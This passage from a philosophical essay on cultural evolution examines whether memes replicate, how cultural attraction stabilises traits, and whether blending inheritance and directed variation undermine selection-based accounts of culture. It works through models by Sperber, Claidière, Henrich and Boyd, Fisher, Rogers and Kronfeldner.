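3. The process that produces B must get the information that makes B similar to A from A itself.

Most arguments about memes concern the last condition. Suppose Ana laughs and Ben starts laughing too. Her laugh causes his and resembles it, but Ben already knew how to laugh. If Ana had a wheezing laugh, Ben would still laugh in his own way. Claidière and colleagues use contagious laughter as an example of behaviour that triggers a response without serving as a model for it.

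In their subtler example, a lecturer writes "recieve" on the board and a student writes "receive" in her notes. Most of her letters match his, and she wouldn't have written the word if he hadn't. But her correction shows that she took the spelling from her own memory. A scribe who couldn't read the language would have copied the error. Errors are therefore a good way to detect replication, because a learner who reconstructs something tends to leave them out.

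The test gives different results for the sound and the meaning of a word such as "dog". A child can hear the sound and imitate it, but she can't observe the meaning. When her father says "what a nice dog!" about a terrier, she has to work out for herself that the word also covers poodles but not cats. Claidière and colleagues conclude that copying can explain how the sound spreads but not how the meaning does. This seems slightly too strong. If English speakers used "dog" for cats, the child would have learned that instead, so she does learn from them which of the categories available to her the word picks out, even though she supplies the rest of the meaning herself.

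Sperber's last condition resembles the hammer test for parenthood, so his objection applies to more than memes. A badly copied hammer still has a parent, but Ben's laugh has none, because nothing particular to Ana's laugh reappears in his. If most of culture spreads the way laughter does, cultural items have no offspring, not even inexact ones. If it spreads the way the meaning of "dog" does, they may have offspring that inherit only a little from them.

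### How attraction keeps a trait stable

Sperber's own explanation of cultural stability is cultural attraction. Suppose people learn a song by ear, and nearly everyone finds 100 beats a minute a comfortable speed. A singer who hears a faster version remembers it as slower than it was, and sings it at a speed halfway between what she heard and 100. If the song starts at 140 beats, the next three singers take it at 120, 110 and 105. A song that starts too slow speeds up in the same way, and nobody has to intend or know about either change.

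Now suppose that singers also make random errors, typically of about 5 beats a minute. If they had no preferred speed and copied what they heard, the errors would accumulate, and after a hundred singers the song would typically be about 50 beats a minute away from where it started. With the shared preference, it stays within about 6 beats of 100 most of the time, because each singer undoes half of the previous deviation. The song is therefore more stable when singers transform it than when they try to copy it, as long as they all move it toward the same speed.

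But this stability does little to help selection. If each generation learned from singers who were 4 beats faster than average, accurate copying would make the song 40 beats faster in ten generations, as long as some singers remained faster than others. With the shared preference, the average would never rise above 104. Attraction therefore preserves the song but not improvements to it, unless they move it towards what singers already favour.

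The preference for 100 beats is invented, but Claidière and colleagues give a real example of the same process. When a child learns the word "red", her visual system makes one shade stand out, and her idea of red shifts towards that shade rather than staying with the first sample she saw or settling on the average of all the samples. Because people's colour vision is similar, the meaning of "red" stays stable within a language and is much the same across many languages. People vary much more in what they mean by "crimson" or "indigo", unless something in their surroundings, such as indigo-dyed cloth, provides a standard.

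Theorists call the causes that make people transform things in similar ways, such as colour vision, factors of attraction. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, finds three kinds in the literature. The first is the knowledge, feelings and habits of thought that people use to reconstruct what they learn. The second is motivation, as when the Qing dynasty made the Manchu haircut compulsory on pain of death. The third is the environment, since nobody makes clay pots where there is no clay. The haircut fits the definition awkwardly, because the threat explains why men adopted it, but they may have copied it very exactly instead of transforming it.

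### Four frames and a matrix

Claidière and colleagues describe culture using four nested frames, and attraction requires much less than memetics does. Memetics belongs in the narrowest frame, the replicative one. Most mathematical models of culture belong in the selectional frame, which doesn't require replication. Attraction needs only the evolutionary frame, in which earlier frequencies largely explain later ones. If a radio station chose a village's songs at random every week, only the widest frame, the populational one, would fit.

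To represent attraction, Claidière and colleagues use what they call an evolutionary causal matrix. It lists how many new items of each type result, on average, from one item of each existing type. Their example is the Latin word "data", which English speakers borrowed and pronounced as either "dar-ta" or "day-ta". The second pronunciation fits better with English, so people who hear "dar-ta" often say "day-ta" themselves, while the reverse is rare. The numbers are made up:

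| | New cases of "dar-ta" | New cases of "day-ta" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From each "dar-ta" | 5 | 4 |
| From each "day-ta" | 0.1 | 5 |

Suppose we start with 90 cases of "dar-ta" and 10 of "day-ta". In the next round there are 90 × 5 + 10 × 0.1 = 451 cases of "dar-ta" and 90 × 4 + 10 × 5 = 410 of "day-ta". The share of "day-ta" rises from 10% to 48% in that round, reaches 63% in the next, and eventually settles at 86%.

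Each pronunciation produces five new cases of its own kind, so "day-ta" doesn't spread by being better at reproducing itself. Counting offspring of both kinds, "dar-ta" is more fertile, with 9 offspring to 5.1, but its share falls because four of its nine offspring are "day-ta". The rich parents in Godfrey-Smith's wealth example lost their advantage in the same way.

In a matrix for ordinary selection, almost all the entries off the diagonal are zero or close to it. Claidière and colleagues give a case in which each A produces 4 new As, each B produces 5 new Bs, and each produces only 0.001 of the other. B then takes over, and A survives only as a rare mutation. They conclude that selection is a special case of attraction, in which items affect the population mainly by producing more of their own kind. There is no sharp mathematical boundary between the two, since mutation becomes attraction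 if its rate rises far enough and in one direction. Observation is needed to determine how much of culture fits a near-diagonal matrix, because the matrices, which Claidière and colleagues call a sketch, don't measure this.

These matrices can also have zeros on the diagonal, which means that no type of item directly produces its own kind. Suppose each person who knows a folktale tells it to six listeners, and a listener needs to hear it five times to remember it. Memories produce tellings and tellings produce memories. Each memory leads to 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 new ones, so the number of people who know the tale grows by a fifth in every cycle. Claidière and colleagues think it is a weak analogy to call the memory the gene and the telling its effect, as a memeticist might, because no germ line joins one mind to the next and the tellings matter as much as the memories. They allow that one could count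 only the memories and treat the tellings as a means of transmission, but this would ignore how people put a memory together from several tellings and then find new words for it.

Claidière and colleagues accept that selection can occur without replication, so they reject the first premise of the memetic argument. But they mainly dispute the second, because they think attraction causes much of what looks like the effect of cultural selection. For example, a kayak could become better suited to its builders partly because they all tend to alter it in the same useful way.

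### Selection without replicators

Atran (2001) criticized memes in *The Trouble with Memes*, arguing that people rarely transmit culture faithfully because their minds constantly transform what they hear. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, granted critics' psychological claims for the sake of argument and built three mathematical models to show that selection could still achieve a lot even without faithful transmission.

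The first model concerns beliefs about the Moon, which range from 0 (the Moon is a conscious being with moods) to 1 (it is a lifeless rock). Mixed beliefs are possible, such as that physical laws move the Moon while its colour shows its mood, but people find them odd and simplify them. In a simulation of 200 people, learners who encountered a belief below 0.6 adopted one halfway between it and 0, and those who encountered a belief above 0.6 adopted one halfway between it and 1. Learners also slightly favoured people with higher values, and were 5% more likely to learn from someone at 1 than from someone at 0.

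The mixed beliefs soon disappeared, since the pull towards the extremes was so strong. From then on, the share of people who thought the Moon was a rock, *p*, followed the standard equation for competing replicators:

change in *p* = *p*(*w*₁ − *w*)/*w*

Here *w*₁ is how often those people serve as models and *w* is the average for everyone. If they start as 40% of the population, they make up about 41% after one round and 90% after just over fifty, and eventually everyone agrees with them. The 5% preference determines the outcome, although it is far weaker than the tendency to transform beliefs.

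Strong attraction can make selection easier to model, because it sorts vague beliefs into distinct types that are passed on reliably. A learner picks up from another person only which extreme to move towards and works out the rest herself, as a child does with the word "dog". But selection needs at least two attractors. The song had only one, so there were no lasting alternatives for selection to act on.

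In the second model, beliefs are already distinct, but people are bad at telling who holds which. Suppose everyone in a village holds belief A, and learners misjudge 20% of the people they observe. If each learner copied one person, 20% would end up with belief B, and after several rounds the village would be split almost evenly. But if each learner observes ten people and adopts whichever belief seems most common, only about 2% end up with B. The village as a whole passes on its beliefs fairly accurately even though its members often misjudge what others believe. Henrich and Boyd also show that a belief can spread under these conditions if it makes people twice as successful and learners prefer to copy successful people. They concede that a very slight advantage would not be enough, although it can be in genetic evolution.

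This model shows that a population can preserve improvements without replicators, but it may not show that beliefs form a Darwinian population. If Godfrey-Smith is right about people who adopt the most common behaviour, the belief that spreads in the model is adaptive but has no offspring.

The third model avoids this problem by giving every learner a single teacher. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, say the best arrow maker, and nobody ever makes an exact copy. Most learners end up worse than she is, but a few do better through luck. The average skill changes in each round by

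−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

where *α* is how far the typical learner falls short of the teacher, *β* measures how much learners differ from one another, and *N* is the number of learners. If *α* is 5 and *β* is 1, a group of 50 gets worse by about 0.5 in each round, while a group of 100 improves by about 0.2. The break-even point is between 83 and 84 learners. In a larger group, it is more likely that somebody will surpass the teacher and become the next one.

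Sloppy copying is therefore not always an obstacle. Skill declines if everyone makes the same mistake, but very different mistakes give the next generation more to choose from. Henrich used this model to argue that a sudden fall in population led to the loss of technology in Tasmania over the last 8,000 years. The model assumes that learners can recognize the best arrow maker and all have access to her, which is more plausible for arrows than for medicines whose effects take years to appear.

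These models refute the premise that selection needs replicators. They don't show that culture evolves by selection, which depends on how many attractors there are, how people choose whom to copy and how much their errors differ. Defenders and critics of memes had both assumed that the debate depended on whether copying is exact, and Gil-White seems right to say that both were "chasing a mirage".

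### What counts as an attractor

Whether selection is a special case of attraction depends on what "attractor" means, and Buskell finds four meanings in the literature. An attractor can be a pattern in how individuals transform what they learn, a point around which variants cluster, any variant that becomes more common, or an equilibrium at which a population settles.

Buskell uses a model of smoking by Claidière and Sperber to separate these meanings of "attractor". In the model, people smoke between 0 and 30 cigarettes a day. New smokers prefer to learn from people who smoke ten, but then tend to shift towards either five or twenty-five. If they choose whom to learn from at random, habits cluster around five and twenty-five. If the preference for people who smoke ten is strong enough, habits cluster around ten, even though learners still tend to shift towards five or twenty-five. Ten is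 then an attractor if the word means a point where variants cluster, but not if it means a point towards which learners transform what they learn.

Claidière and colleagues define an attractor as any type whose relative frequency tends to increase. On that definition selection is necessarily a kind of attraction, since a trait that selection favours becomes more common, and we learn nothing about culture by calling it one. If attraction means that learners transform traits in a particular direction, it is a separate process that can help or oppose selection, and whether it explains a given trend is a real question. Buskell doesn't dispute either premise of the memetic argument. But on his analysis, anyone who rejects the second premise must show that learners transformed the trait, not just that it changed in a consistent direction.

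The proportion of Renaissance portraits in which the sitter looks straight at the viewer rose over time, and Olivier Morin has attributed this partly to a general human preference for a direct gaze. Even young babies prefer such pictures. Lewens remarks that the framework of attraction is so broad that it is hard to see how any episode could be inconsistent with it, and that the specific preference is what explains the trend. It also isn't obvious that the trend is a case of attraction. It would be if painters reproduced averted eyes as direct ones, but if direct-gaze portraits became famous and painters then imitated them, that would be selection. Scott-Phillips (2018) rejects the charge that the theory is circular, arguing that attractors are only statistical patterns and don't cause anything. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't establish which causes produced the portraits.

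### Combining the two, and what is left of memes

Lewens thinks theorists should use selection and attraction together, as biologists do in evolutionary developmental biology. That field studies how development makes some variations more likely than others. Selection determines which of the variations that arise will spread, and over time it also changes how organisms develop. Similarly, cooks with the same training tend to invent certain dishes and not others. Diners' choices then determine which dishes last, and those dishes become part of the next cooks' training.

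Lewens's view conflicts with both premises of the memetic argument. He holds that people can reproduce a cake without copying it step by step, by tasting it and relying on what they already know about baking, and that such resemblance can contribute to cultural adaptation. He also denies that cultural adaptation always requires cultural selection, so we can't infer from a kayak's good design that selection produced it. His comparison with development seems the most promising way to settle the dispute, though it still has to be worked out case by case. Attraction accounts for nearly all of the outcome in the case of the song, while for beliefs about the Moon it determines the options and selection determines which of them spread.

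Dennett has since offered two defences of memes, both discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One relaxes the definition so that memes are "ways" of doing or making something that people pick up through their senses, and any sufficiently faithful resemblance is enough, even if attraction produces it. Memes are then common, but the word means little more than "cultural variant" and no longer supports the idea that culture has a counterpart to genes.

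The other defence is to keep the strict definition and accept that only some cultural items are memes. This seems more useful because it separates things that behave differently. Good candidates for memes include the sound of a word, a prayer that people learn by heart, and a shoelace knot that a child copies movement by movement. In these cases, copying can preserve details that nobody would reconstruct. Nothing about dogs suggests the sound "dog", so it would be lost if speakers stopped copying it. But people who forgot the word "red" would probably still find the same shade of red the most striking.

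## Blending inheritance in learned traits

Many learned traits come in degrees, unlike the sound of the word "dog", which a child either picks up or doesn't. An apprentice who has studied one potter's tall jars and another's short ones may end up making jars of a height in between. If every apprentice does this, each generation's jars will be more alike than the last, until selection has no differences left to act on. Critics of cultural evolution call this the problem of blending inheritance, which first arose for Darwin's theory of animals and plants.

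### Jenkin's rare advantage

The engineer Fleeming Jenkin divided variation into two kinds in *The Origin of Species* (1867), his anonymous review of Darwin's book. Common variation, such as slightly longer or shorter legs, occurs in every individual. Jenkin accepted that selection could make hares faster by acting on this variation, but he didn't think it could give them a new organ. His main criticism concerned the rare "sport", an individual born with something unusual, such as a sixth finger. According to Morris (1994), Darwin came to think the review was the most valuable critique of the *Origin* he had read.

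Jenkin imagined a species in which a million animals are born and ten thousand survive to breed, so an ordinary animal has a 1 in 100 chance. A sport, or single mutant, has twice that chance but still dies young 49 times out of 50. If it survives, it mates with an ordinary animal, and their young are intermediate, with half its advantage. Jenkin supposed that it has 100 young, of which one or two survive. The next generation has a quarter of the advantage and the one after that an eighth, and soon the advantage is too small to matter. He illustrated this with a white sailor shipwrecked on an island of Black people, arguing that the sailor's descendants would never turn the island white. The illustration assumes that the sailor is racially superior, but the argument doesn't depend on that assumption.

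The arithmetic is slightly wrong. Ten thousand survivors make five thousand couples, so each couple must have 200 young, not 100, to produce the next million. With 200 young, about three of the sport's offspring survive. They leave 600 young with a quarter of its advantage, and those leave about 1,500 with an eighth. The advantage halves each generation, but the number of animals that share it more than doubles, so blending spreads the improvement thinly without destroying it.

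A. S. Davis answered Jenkin in 1871 with a mathematical model. Rogers (2015), in *Rate of Adaptive Evolution under Blending Inheritance*, calls it the first coherent, quantitative model of evolution. Hardly anyone noticed it for over a century. Davis found that a single mutant with twice the normal fitness permanently raises the average fitness of a population of *N* by a proportion of about 2/*N*. In Jenkin's population of a million animals, the increase is about two parts in a million.

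Jenkin conceded that if all the sport's descendants inherited its peculiarity undiluted, they would soon replace the old species. He thought such inheritance contrary to ordinary experience, but genes turned out to work in much this way.

### Fisher's halving of the variance

The geneticist Ronald Fisher (1930), in *The Nature of Inheritance*, the opening chapter of his book on natural selection, worked out how fast blending makes a population uniform. He measured variation by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose one parent differs from the mean by *x* and the other by *y*, and their offspring's trait is exactly halfway between theirs. The offspring then differs from the mean by (*x* + *y*)/2, and the square of that is

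(*x*² + *y*² + 2*xy*)/4

Across the population, *x*² and *y*² both average to the variance, *V*. If parents pair at random, *xy* averages to zero, because a tall parent is as likely to have a short mate as a tall one. The offspring's variance is therefore 2*V*/4, or half the parents' variance. A variance of 100 becomes 50, then 25, and after ten generations it is below 0.1. With *n* unrelated sources in place of two parents, each generation divides the variance by *n*. With five sources, a variance of 100 becomes 20, then 4, and then 0.8.

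Blending reduces variance more slowly when similar individuals mate. If the correlation between mates is *r*, the variance shrinks to (1 + *r*)/2 of its previous value, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves three quarters of it. Jenkin dismissed such pairing as most improbable. Wimsatt (2002) remarks in *Using False Models to Elaborate Constraints on Processes* that Jenkin was not very observant of his own society.

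The variance doesn't fall to zero if something adds fresh variation. Let each generation add an amount *E* after the averaging:

new variance = *V*/2 + *E*

If *E* is 20, a variance of 100 falls to 70, then 55, then 47.5, and approaches 40. If the population starts uniform, its variance rises to 20, then 30, then 35, and approaches the same level. In general, the variance approaches 2*E*, where blending removes as much variance as new variation adds.

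Fisher pointed out that most variation under blending inheritance would be very recent. Half of it would be new in each generation, and less than a thousandth would be ten generations old. Selection would have to act on new variation almost at once, and nearly every animal would have to be a mutant to maintain the supply. Real mutations are much too rare for that. Animals stay variable because their genes don't blend. Wimsatt models blending with beakers of red and clear water that mix in pairs. Two pink beakers can only make more pink, but two pink flowers that each carry one gene for red and one for white can have red and white offspring. When genes are inherited this way, the variance in a large population hardly falls unless selection reduces it.

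### Potters who make mistakes

Mistakes in learning are far more common than mutations. Boyd and Richerson built this difference into a model in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). Each learner observes *n* people, misjudges each of them a little, and adopts the average of what she thinks she saw. If *E* is the variance of these misjudgements, then

new variance = (*V* + *E*)/*n*

which settles at *E*/(*n* − 1). With two teachers this comes to *E*, only half of the earlier result, because the learner now averages her errors along with everything else.

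Both results can describe the same pottery. Suppose each apprentice aims for the average height of two potters' jars but typically misses it by 4.5 mm, which adds a variance of about 20 mm². The variance of the heights potters aim for settles at about 20 mm², and the variance of the jars themselves at about 40 mm². Apprentices learn from the jars, so accidental differences between jars can affect what the next generation aims for.

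*Model 8*, from an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, reproduces Boyd and Richerson's result. The simulation started with 1,000 people whose values had a variance of 1, and in each generation everyone adopted the average of five others. Without errors, everyone ended up with the same value. When the errors had a variance of 0.5, the population's variance settled at about 0.124, close to the 0.125 that the formula predicts and about an eighth of the starting variance. Errors therefore preserve only some of the variation, and they preserve less when people learn from more teachers.

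The model shows that frequent error can sustain variation, but it doesn't measure how much people err in practice. Frequent error seems a safe assumption for handmade things, because people misremember, and they alter tools as they copy them.

Blending may even be useful when people learn this inaccurately. If each apprentice copied one randomly chosen potter and added her own errors, the variance would grow by 20 every generation indefinitely. Richerson and Boyd suggest that averaging could keep cultural variation from "growing disastrously large" (quoted in Feldbacher-Escamilla and Baraghith, *Cultural Inheritance in Generalized Darwinism*, 2020). Averaging ten jars also gives an apprentice a better estimate of the right height than copying one, provided that the potters' errors are independent.

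### Which traits people really average

This matters only for traits that people average, and other ways of learning can easily look like averaging. Suppose half the potters in a town make tall unglazed jars and the other half make short glazed ones. An apprentice might copy the height from one potter and the glazing from another. If everyone did this at random, the town would have four sorts of jar instead of two, and half the jars would still have a glaze. Recombining discrete parts breaks up old combinations but preserves the parts.

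An apprentice might also watch ten potters but copy only one. If she picks at random, the expected loss of variance is tiny. In a town of 100 potters, chance would take about 69 generations to halve the variance, whereas averaging two teachers halves it in one. If she adopts the most common decoration, rarer ones may soon disappear, but she still hasn't blended anything. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Baraghith distinguish choosing among existing variants from blending because only blending creates a new variant.

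The usual examples of blending are a British person who moves to the United States and ends up with a transatlantic accent, and the child of a liberal father and a conservative mother who becomes a political moderate. Accents are a plausible case, because the pitch and length of a vowel vary along a scale. Politics is less clear, because a voter who sides with the right on seven issues and with the left on three may hold each of those views in full. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Baraghith describe a blended voter as someone who acts 70% in line with the right and 30% in line with the left, but that description also fits this voter, whose positions look like an average only when they are added up.

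A child's height often falls between her parents' heights, even though it depends on many discrete genes. Dawkins thought memes might be similar. According to Gil-White (2008), in *Let the meme be (a meme)*, he admitted that memes seem to blend but thought this might be an illusion. One could test this on apprentices who each learn from two teachers, both of whom make jars of middling height. If the apprentices' jars differ in height by more than their errors explain, the teachers were probably passing on hidden parts in different combinations. *Five clarifications about cultural evolution* (2013) argues that ideas are neither discrete nor continuous, because the brain spreads each one over many neurons that respond to tiny features. That may be right about brains, but the variance depends on what learners do with the differences they observe, which researchers can measure without knowing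 how neurons store ideas.

Even a trait that people could easily average may not blend. Henrich and Boyd report that among Illinois farmers who rent land for a share of the crop, nearly all contracts split it either 1 to 1 or 2 to 1 in the landowner's favor. They add that contracts hardly vary within a community, although the quality of the land does. A farmer who knew both customs could propose a ratio of 1.5 to 1, but hardly anyone seems to. Simple ratios are easier to remember and may act as attractors, as the two extreme beliefs about the Moon did. We can't tell from the contracts how each farmer learned, so some may have averaged what they saw and then rounded the result, but even then the two customs have not merged.

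For many other traits, an average makes no sense. No spelling lies halfway between "colour" and "color", and averaging the rules for driving on the left and on the right would put drivers in the middle of the road. Wimsatt argues that blending can't be common in culture, because people hand down rich and diverse traditions almost unchanged over many generations. Such stability is better evidence than the world's totals of 10,000 religions and 6,800 languages, which are the basis of a cruder argument cited by Feldbacher-Escamilla and Baraghith. The totals are weak evidence because separate peoples could each blend towards their own average and still differ from one another. Stability is stronger evidence because variation that survives blending only through constant error must be recent. If two old variants persist side by side among people who learn freely from both, those people are probably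 not averaging them.

The condition that people learn freely matters because it is often not met. Apprentices may learn only from potters of their own school, which slows blending just as pairing like with like does. What people learn first also affects what they accept later. In Wimsatt's example, evolutionists and creationists acquire different standards for judging what they hear next, so their views stay apart even when they read the same books.

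Averaging is most plausible for quantities that people judge by eye or ear and adjust in small steps, such as the height of a jar or the length of a vowel. Most of the evidence for averaging consists of everyday examples, whereas the evidence that many other traits don't blend is fairly strong.

### Losing variation and losing parents

Copying errors can restore the variation that blending removes, but they don't help identify a jar's parents. Suppose an apprentice makes a jar whose height is the average of ten others. If one of the ten had been 10 mm taller, hers would have been 1 mm taller. By the counterfactual test for hammers, all ten are parents, but each has a tenth of the influence it would have had if she had copied it alone. The more jars she averages, the closer she comes to working from a general idea of a jar rather than from particular parents.

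Loss of variation and loss of clear parentage don't always go together. An apprentice who averages the jars of two known masters has definite cultural parents, although the practice halves the variance. A potter who takes each feature of a jar from a different one of a hundred half-remembered pots may preserve all the variation in those features, but nobody could identify the parent pots. She may also have learned glazing from someone who taught her nothing about shape. Wimsatt points out that organisms that mate for one trait mate for all of them, whereas people can learn each trait from a different person.

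Learners who average may also give their teachers unequal weight. Feldbacher-Escamilla and Baraghith propose a model in which learners weight each variant by its past success. If each apprentice gives one master's jars a weight of 70% and another's 30%, the new variance is 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the old one, compared with 50% for equal weights. At 90% and 10%, it is 82%, and the first master is almost the only parent. Unequal weights therefore preserve more variation and make parentage clearer, while a higher error rate helps only with the loss of variation.

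### How much blending slows improvement

Averaging narrows the spread of a trait but leaves its mean where it was. If apprentices learn only from potters whose jars are better than usual, the average of those jars is also better than usual, and the next generation improves. Suppose taller jars are better, and only the half of the potters with the taller jars take apprentices. Each apprentice averages the jars of one or more of these potters, chosen at random, and adds errors with a variance of 20. If heights roughly follow a bell curve, the jars settle into a steady improvement:

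| Teachers per apprentice | Variance among the jars | Gain in height per generation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 31 | 4.5 mm |
| 2 | 24 | 3.9 mm |
| 5 | 22 | 3.7 mm |

Blending reduces these potters' progress by less than a fifth. Without errors, however, potters with two teachers each would soon stop improving. Starting from a variance of 100, they would gain roughly 14 mm in total before their jars became identical.

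Rogers reached a far less favorable result for organisms. He compared blending with genetic inheritance, assuming that equally many useful mutations arise under both, and found that adaptation is 2*N* times slower with blending. Take a mutation with an advantage of 1% in a population of 10,000. If it blends, it raises average fitness by about two parts in a hundred million and then has no further effect. If it is inherited as a gene, it has a 2% chance of spreading to the whole population, and if it does, every animal has two copies and is 2% fitter. The expected gain is four parts in ten thousand, 20,000 times larger than with blending.

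The potters do so much better for two reasons. Every potter makes errors, so their variation is what Jenkin called common variation, and he had already granted that selection could work on it. Selection among them is also very strong. A gene with a slight advantage needs many generations to spread, and blending would dilute it long before then. When apprentices ignore half the potters in town, selection has much of its effect before blending can remove the differences between potters. If the apprentices' preferences were weaker, blending would reduce the potters' improvement more.

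Blending therefore doesn't rule out selection on culture. For a simple quantity, such as a jar's height, selection only needs a large supply of new variation, which human error probably provides. Blending could be a more serious problem for complex designs. About half of all random errors make a jar taller, but very few random changes improve something with many interacting parts. Gil-White compares such changes to characters typed by a monkey into a finished essay. He adds that how much error a design can tolerate depends on how quickly selection removes the bad versions. Under blending, selection needs a steady supply of error, but a complex design can tolerate very little. However, averaging also does the most damage to complex designs, which gives people a reason to copy a single version instead. A clockmaker who averaged the gears of two good clocks would probably get one that didn't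 run, and her apprentices would do better to copy either of the originals.

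## Variation guided by foresight

A clockmaker who wants a more accurate clock doesn't alter its gears at random any more than she averages them. She works out which part is making the clock lose time, and changes that part. If most designs improve in this way, selection may deserve little of the credit:

1. Selection explains why a design is good only to the extent that the quality comes from sorting variants rather than from whatever produced them.
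2. Engineers produce variants because they expect them to work, and they are often right.
3. So the quality of engineered designs comes mostly from the engineers, and selection has little left to explain.

Clock plans could form a Darwinian population even if this argument is correct. Lewontin's three conditions don't restrict the source of variation, so the plans could meet them even if a genius had drawn every one. The objection is that selection would then explain very little about why the clocks are good. If a shop stocks the best of ten excellent clocks, it has selected a clock, but that clock is excellent because of the clockmakers' work.

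### Four claims about variation

People often put the objection by remarking that inventors, unlike mutations, aren't blind. The remark can mean at least four things:

1. Some variants are more likely to arise than others.
2. Useful variants are more likely to arise because they would be useful.
3. People pass on changes that they have acquired during their lives.
4. New variants can differ greatly from what came before.

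Some genetic variants, too, are more likely than others. Kronfeldner (2009) points out in *Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* that some parts of a genome mutate more often than others, and that ultraviolet light raises the rate. When biologists call mutation blind, they mean that the chance of a mutation doesn't depend on whether it would help the organism. Kronfeldner takes a formal version of this from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which *u* is the probability that gene A mutates into gene *a*, and *v* is the probability of the reverse. Mutation is directed if *u* is greater than *v* because *a* is fitter than A. The inequality alone isn't enough. For example, apprentices who file gears by hand may make them too thin more often than too thick, since a file only removes metal, but that bias has nothing to do with which gears work.

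By this definition, much of technology has directed variation. In 1943 the biologists Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed that bacteria resistant to a virus had often mutated before they were exposed to it. A cultural counterpart of their experiment would be two coasts where everyone fishes with the same small hooks until larger fish arrive at one of them. If variation were blind, larger hooks would be as likely to appear first on the coast where nobody needs them, which is hard to believe. Claidière and colleagues note that fishers use trial and error but also imagine what a hook of a given size would do before making it.

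Foresight is a separate issue from the inheritance of acquired changes. If antelopes could become faster by practising and their young inherited the extra speed, lions would still eat more of the slow ones, and selection would still act. Foresight is also separate from the size of a change, because a single mutation can alter a body drastically and a clockmaker can foresee the effect of a very small adjustment. Size matters to the objection only because someone who reaches a good design in one step leaves no intermediate versions for selection to act on.

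Critics often conflate these claims by calling culture Lamarckian, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who published his theory of evolution fifty years before Darwin. Kronfeldner shows that the label fits poorly. Lamarck thought that whatever produces new characteristics in organisms also makes them adaptive, so there are no failures to weed out. She calls this complete coupling between the factors that produce variants and those that select them. An engineer whose prototypes always worked would be an example. For real engineers the coupling is only partial, so some prototypes fail and have to be weeded out. Kronfeldner therefore considers directed variation compatible with Darwinism in a wide sense, which includes any theory that makes sorting a necessary part of evolution. Directed variation conflicts only with the narrower Darwinism of modern textbooks, in which mutation is undirected. She adds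 that Darwin himself relied partly on directed variation.

The term "Lamarckian" is an exaggeration when it refers to foresight, and irrelevant when it refers to non-random or large changes. It fits the inheritance of acquired changes best, but only if we count people as the members of the population, rather than cultural variants as Hull does.

### Guided variation and biased copying

In what Boyd and Richerson call guided variation, people learn something from others, improve it by their own efforts, and pass on the improved version. Their theory distinguishes this from biased copying, in which learners choose among existing variants. Houkes describes content biases, which make people prone to learn particular things, such as simple melodies, and context biases, which make them prone to learn from particular people, such as celebrities.

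Suppose everyone on a coast uses 20 mm hooks, but 30 mm hooks would catch the most fish. Each young fisher copies a parent's hook, tries out a few sizes, and settles on a size a tenth of the way from the parent's to the best one. The hooks measure 21 mm after one generation, 21.9 mm after two, and about 26.5 mm after ten. The improvement is cumulative, because a fisher who started from 20 mm would never get beyond 21 mm. Yet all the hooks in any generation are the same size, so none of the improvement comes from some hooks being copied more than others.

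Now suppose that fishers never experiment, but one in ten already uses a 30 mm hook, and learners are twice as likely to copy someone with a 30 mm hook as someone with a 20 mm one. The share of large hooks rises from 10% to 18%, then 31%, 47% and 64%. This process needs existing variation, so it can't start if nobody has a large hook, and it stops once everyone has one.

Guided variation can therefore produce descent with modification in a population where selection has nothing to act on. It resembles Lamarck's theory only in this respect, because the whole population changes together instead of one variant replacing another. The arithmetic is the same as for the song that drifted towards 100 beats a minute, and Claidière and colleagues class guided variation as one of the constructive processes behind cultural attraction. Unlike the singers, who were moving towards what felt comfortable,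 fishers move towards what catches fish.

But fishers can do so only if they can tell which hooks are better. If a large hook catches 5% more fish and catches vary a lot from day to day, nearly half of them will pick the wrong hook after a few days of trials. Fishers would then do better to copy whoever has caught the most over many years, and biased copying would become more important.

### Campbell's reply

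Donald Campbell thought that foresight only moves selection earlier. He described biological evolution and human creativity as blind variation and selective retention. A clockmaker can predict what a thinner gear will do because she remembers what thinner gears did before or was taught it. At some point, somebody had to try things without knowing what would happen and remember what worked. In that case, the foresight attributed to engineers in the objection is a product of earlier selection.

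The strength of this reply depends on what Campbell meant by "blind", and Kronfeldner finds that he gave different answers. In 1974 he said he meant "unjustified", meaning that we can't know in advance whether a new idea is worthwhile. By that standard, even an engineer whose ideas succeed nine times out of ten varies them blindly. Kronfeldner thinks this makes the claim trivial, since it rules out only guaranteed success, which hardly anyone believes in. The claim is still of some use against a careless version of the objection that treats intending an improvement as achieving one.

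If "blind" instead means undirected, as it does in biology, the claim is bold but lacks evidence. Kronfeldner's main example is the chemist August Kekulé, who proposed that the benzene molecule is a ring. Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry influenced which structures he thought of, and he used the same knowledge to judge them. Campbell could answer that this knowledge came from earlier trials. But those trials would also have to be undirected, and earlier chemists used what they knew just as Kekulé did.

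Psychological evidence also counts against the idea that trials are undirected. Experts usually outperform novices at problems that call for creativity, and important creative work tends to come after about a decade of study in a field. Computer programs designed to be creative need a lot of specialist knowledge to avoid producing mostly nonsense. Defenders of blind variation sometimes appeal to spreading activation, in which one idea brings related ideas to mind, but what a person already knows determines which ideas are related. Chance plays a part in discovery, as when Alexander Fleming found penicillin without looking for it, but he needed his training to see that the mould might be useful.

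Perhaps all this knowledge does go back to blind trials in the distant past, if only because natural selection shaped the brain. But selection among ideas is still different from selection among the things people make from them, as with the boatbuilder who burned each kayak. An engineer can calculate how thick a beam must be from a formula that once competed with others, without her beam ever competing with other beams.

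Kronfeldner argues that even if an inventor tries out thousands of undirected ideas in her head, she may publish only the best, so other people receive variants that already tend to be improvements. Variation can thus be blind within one mind but directed within the population that learns from it. Mesoudi's *Blind and incremental or directed and disruptive* (2021) seems right to reject both extreme positions, that cultural variation is blind and that directed variation refutes theories of cultural evolution.

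### Dennett on comprehension

Dennett thinks the amount of foresight in culture has changed over history. In his view, culture began with people spreading habits and sounds they barely understood, and it became less Darwinian as they came to understand more of what they were doing. He convened a workshop on cultural evolution in Santa Fe in 2014, and Godfrey-Smith's summary of it for Cognition and Culture describes a chart adapted from one of Dennett's. Its three axes are comprehension, centralization and saltation (change by large jumps). Culture is more Darwinian when all three are low.

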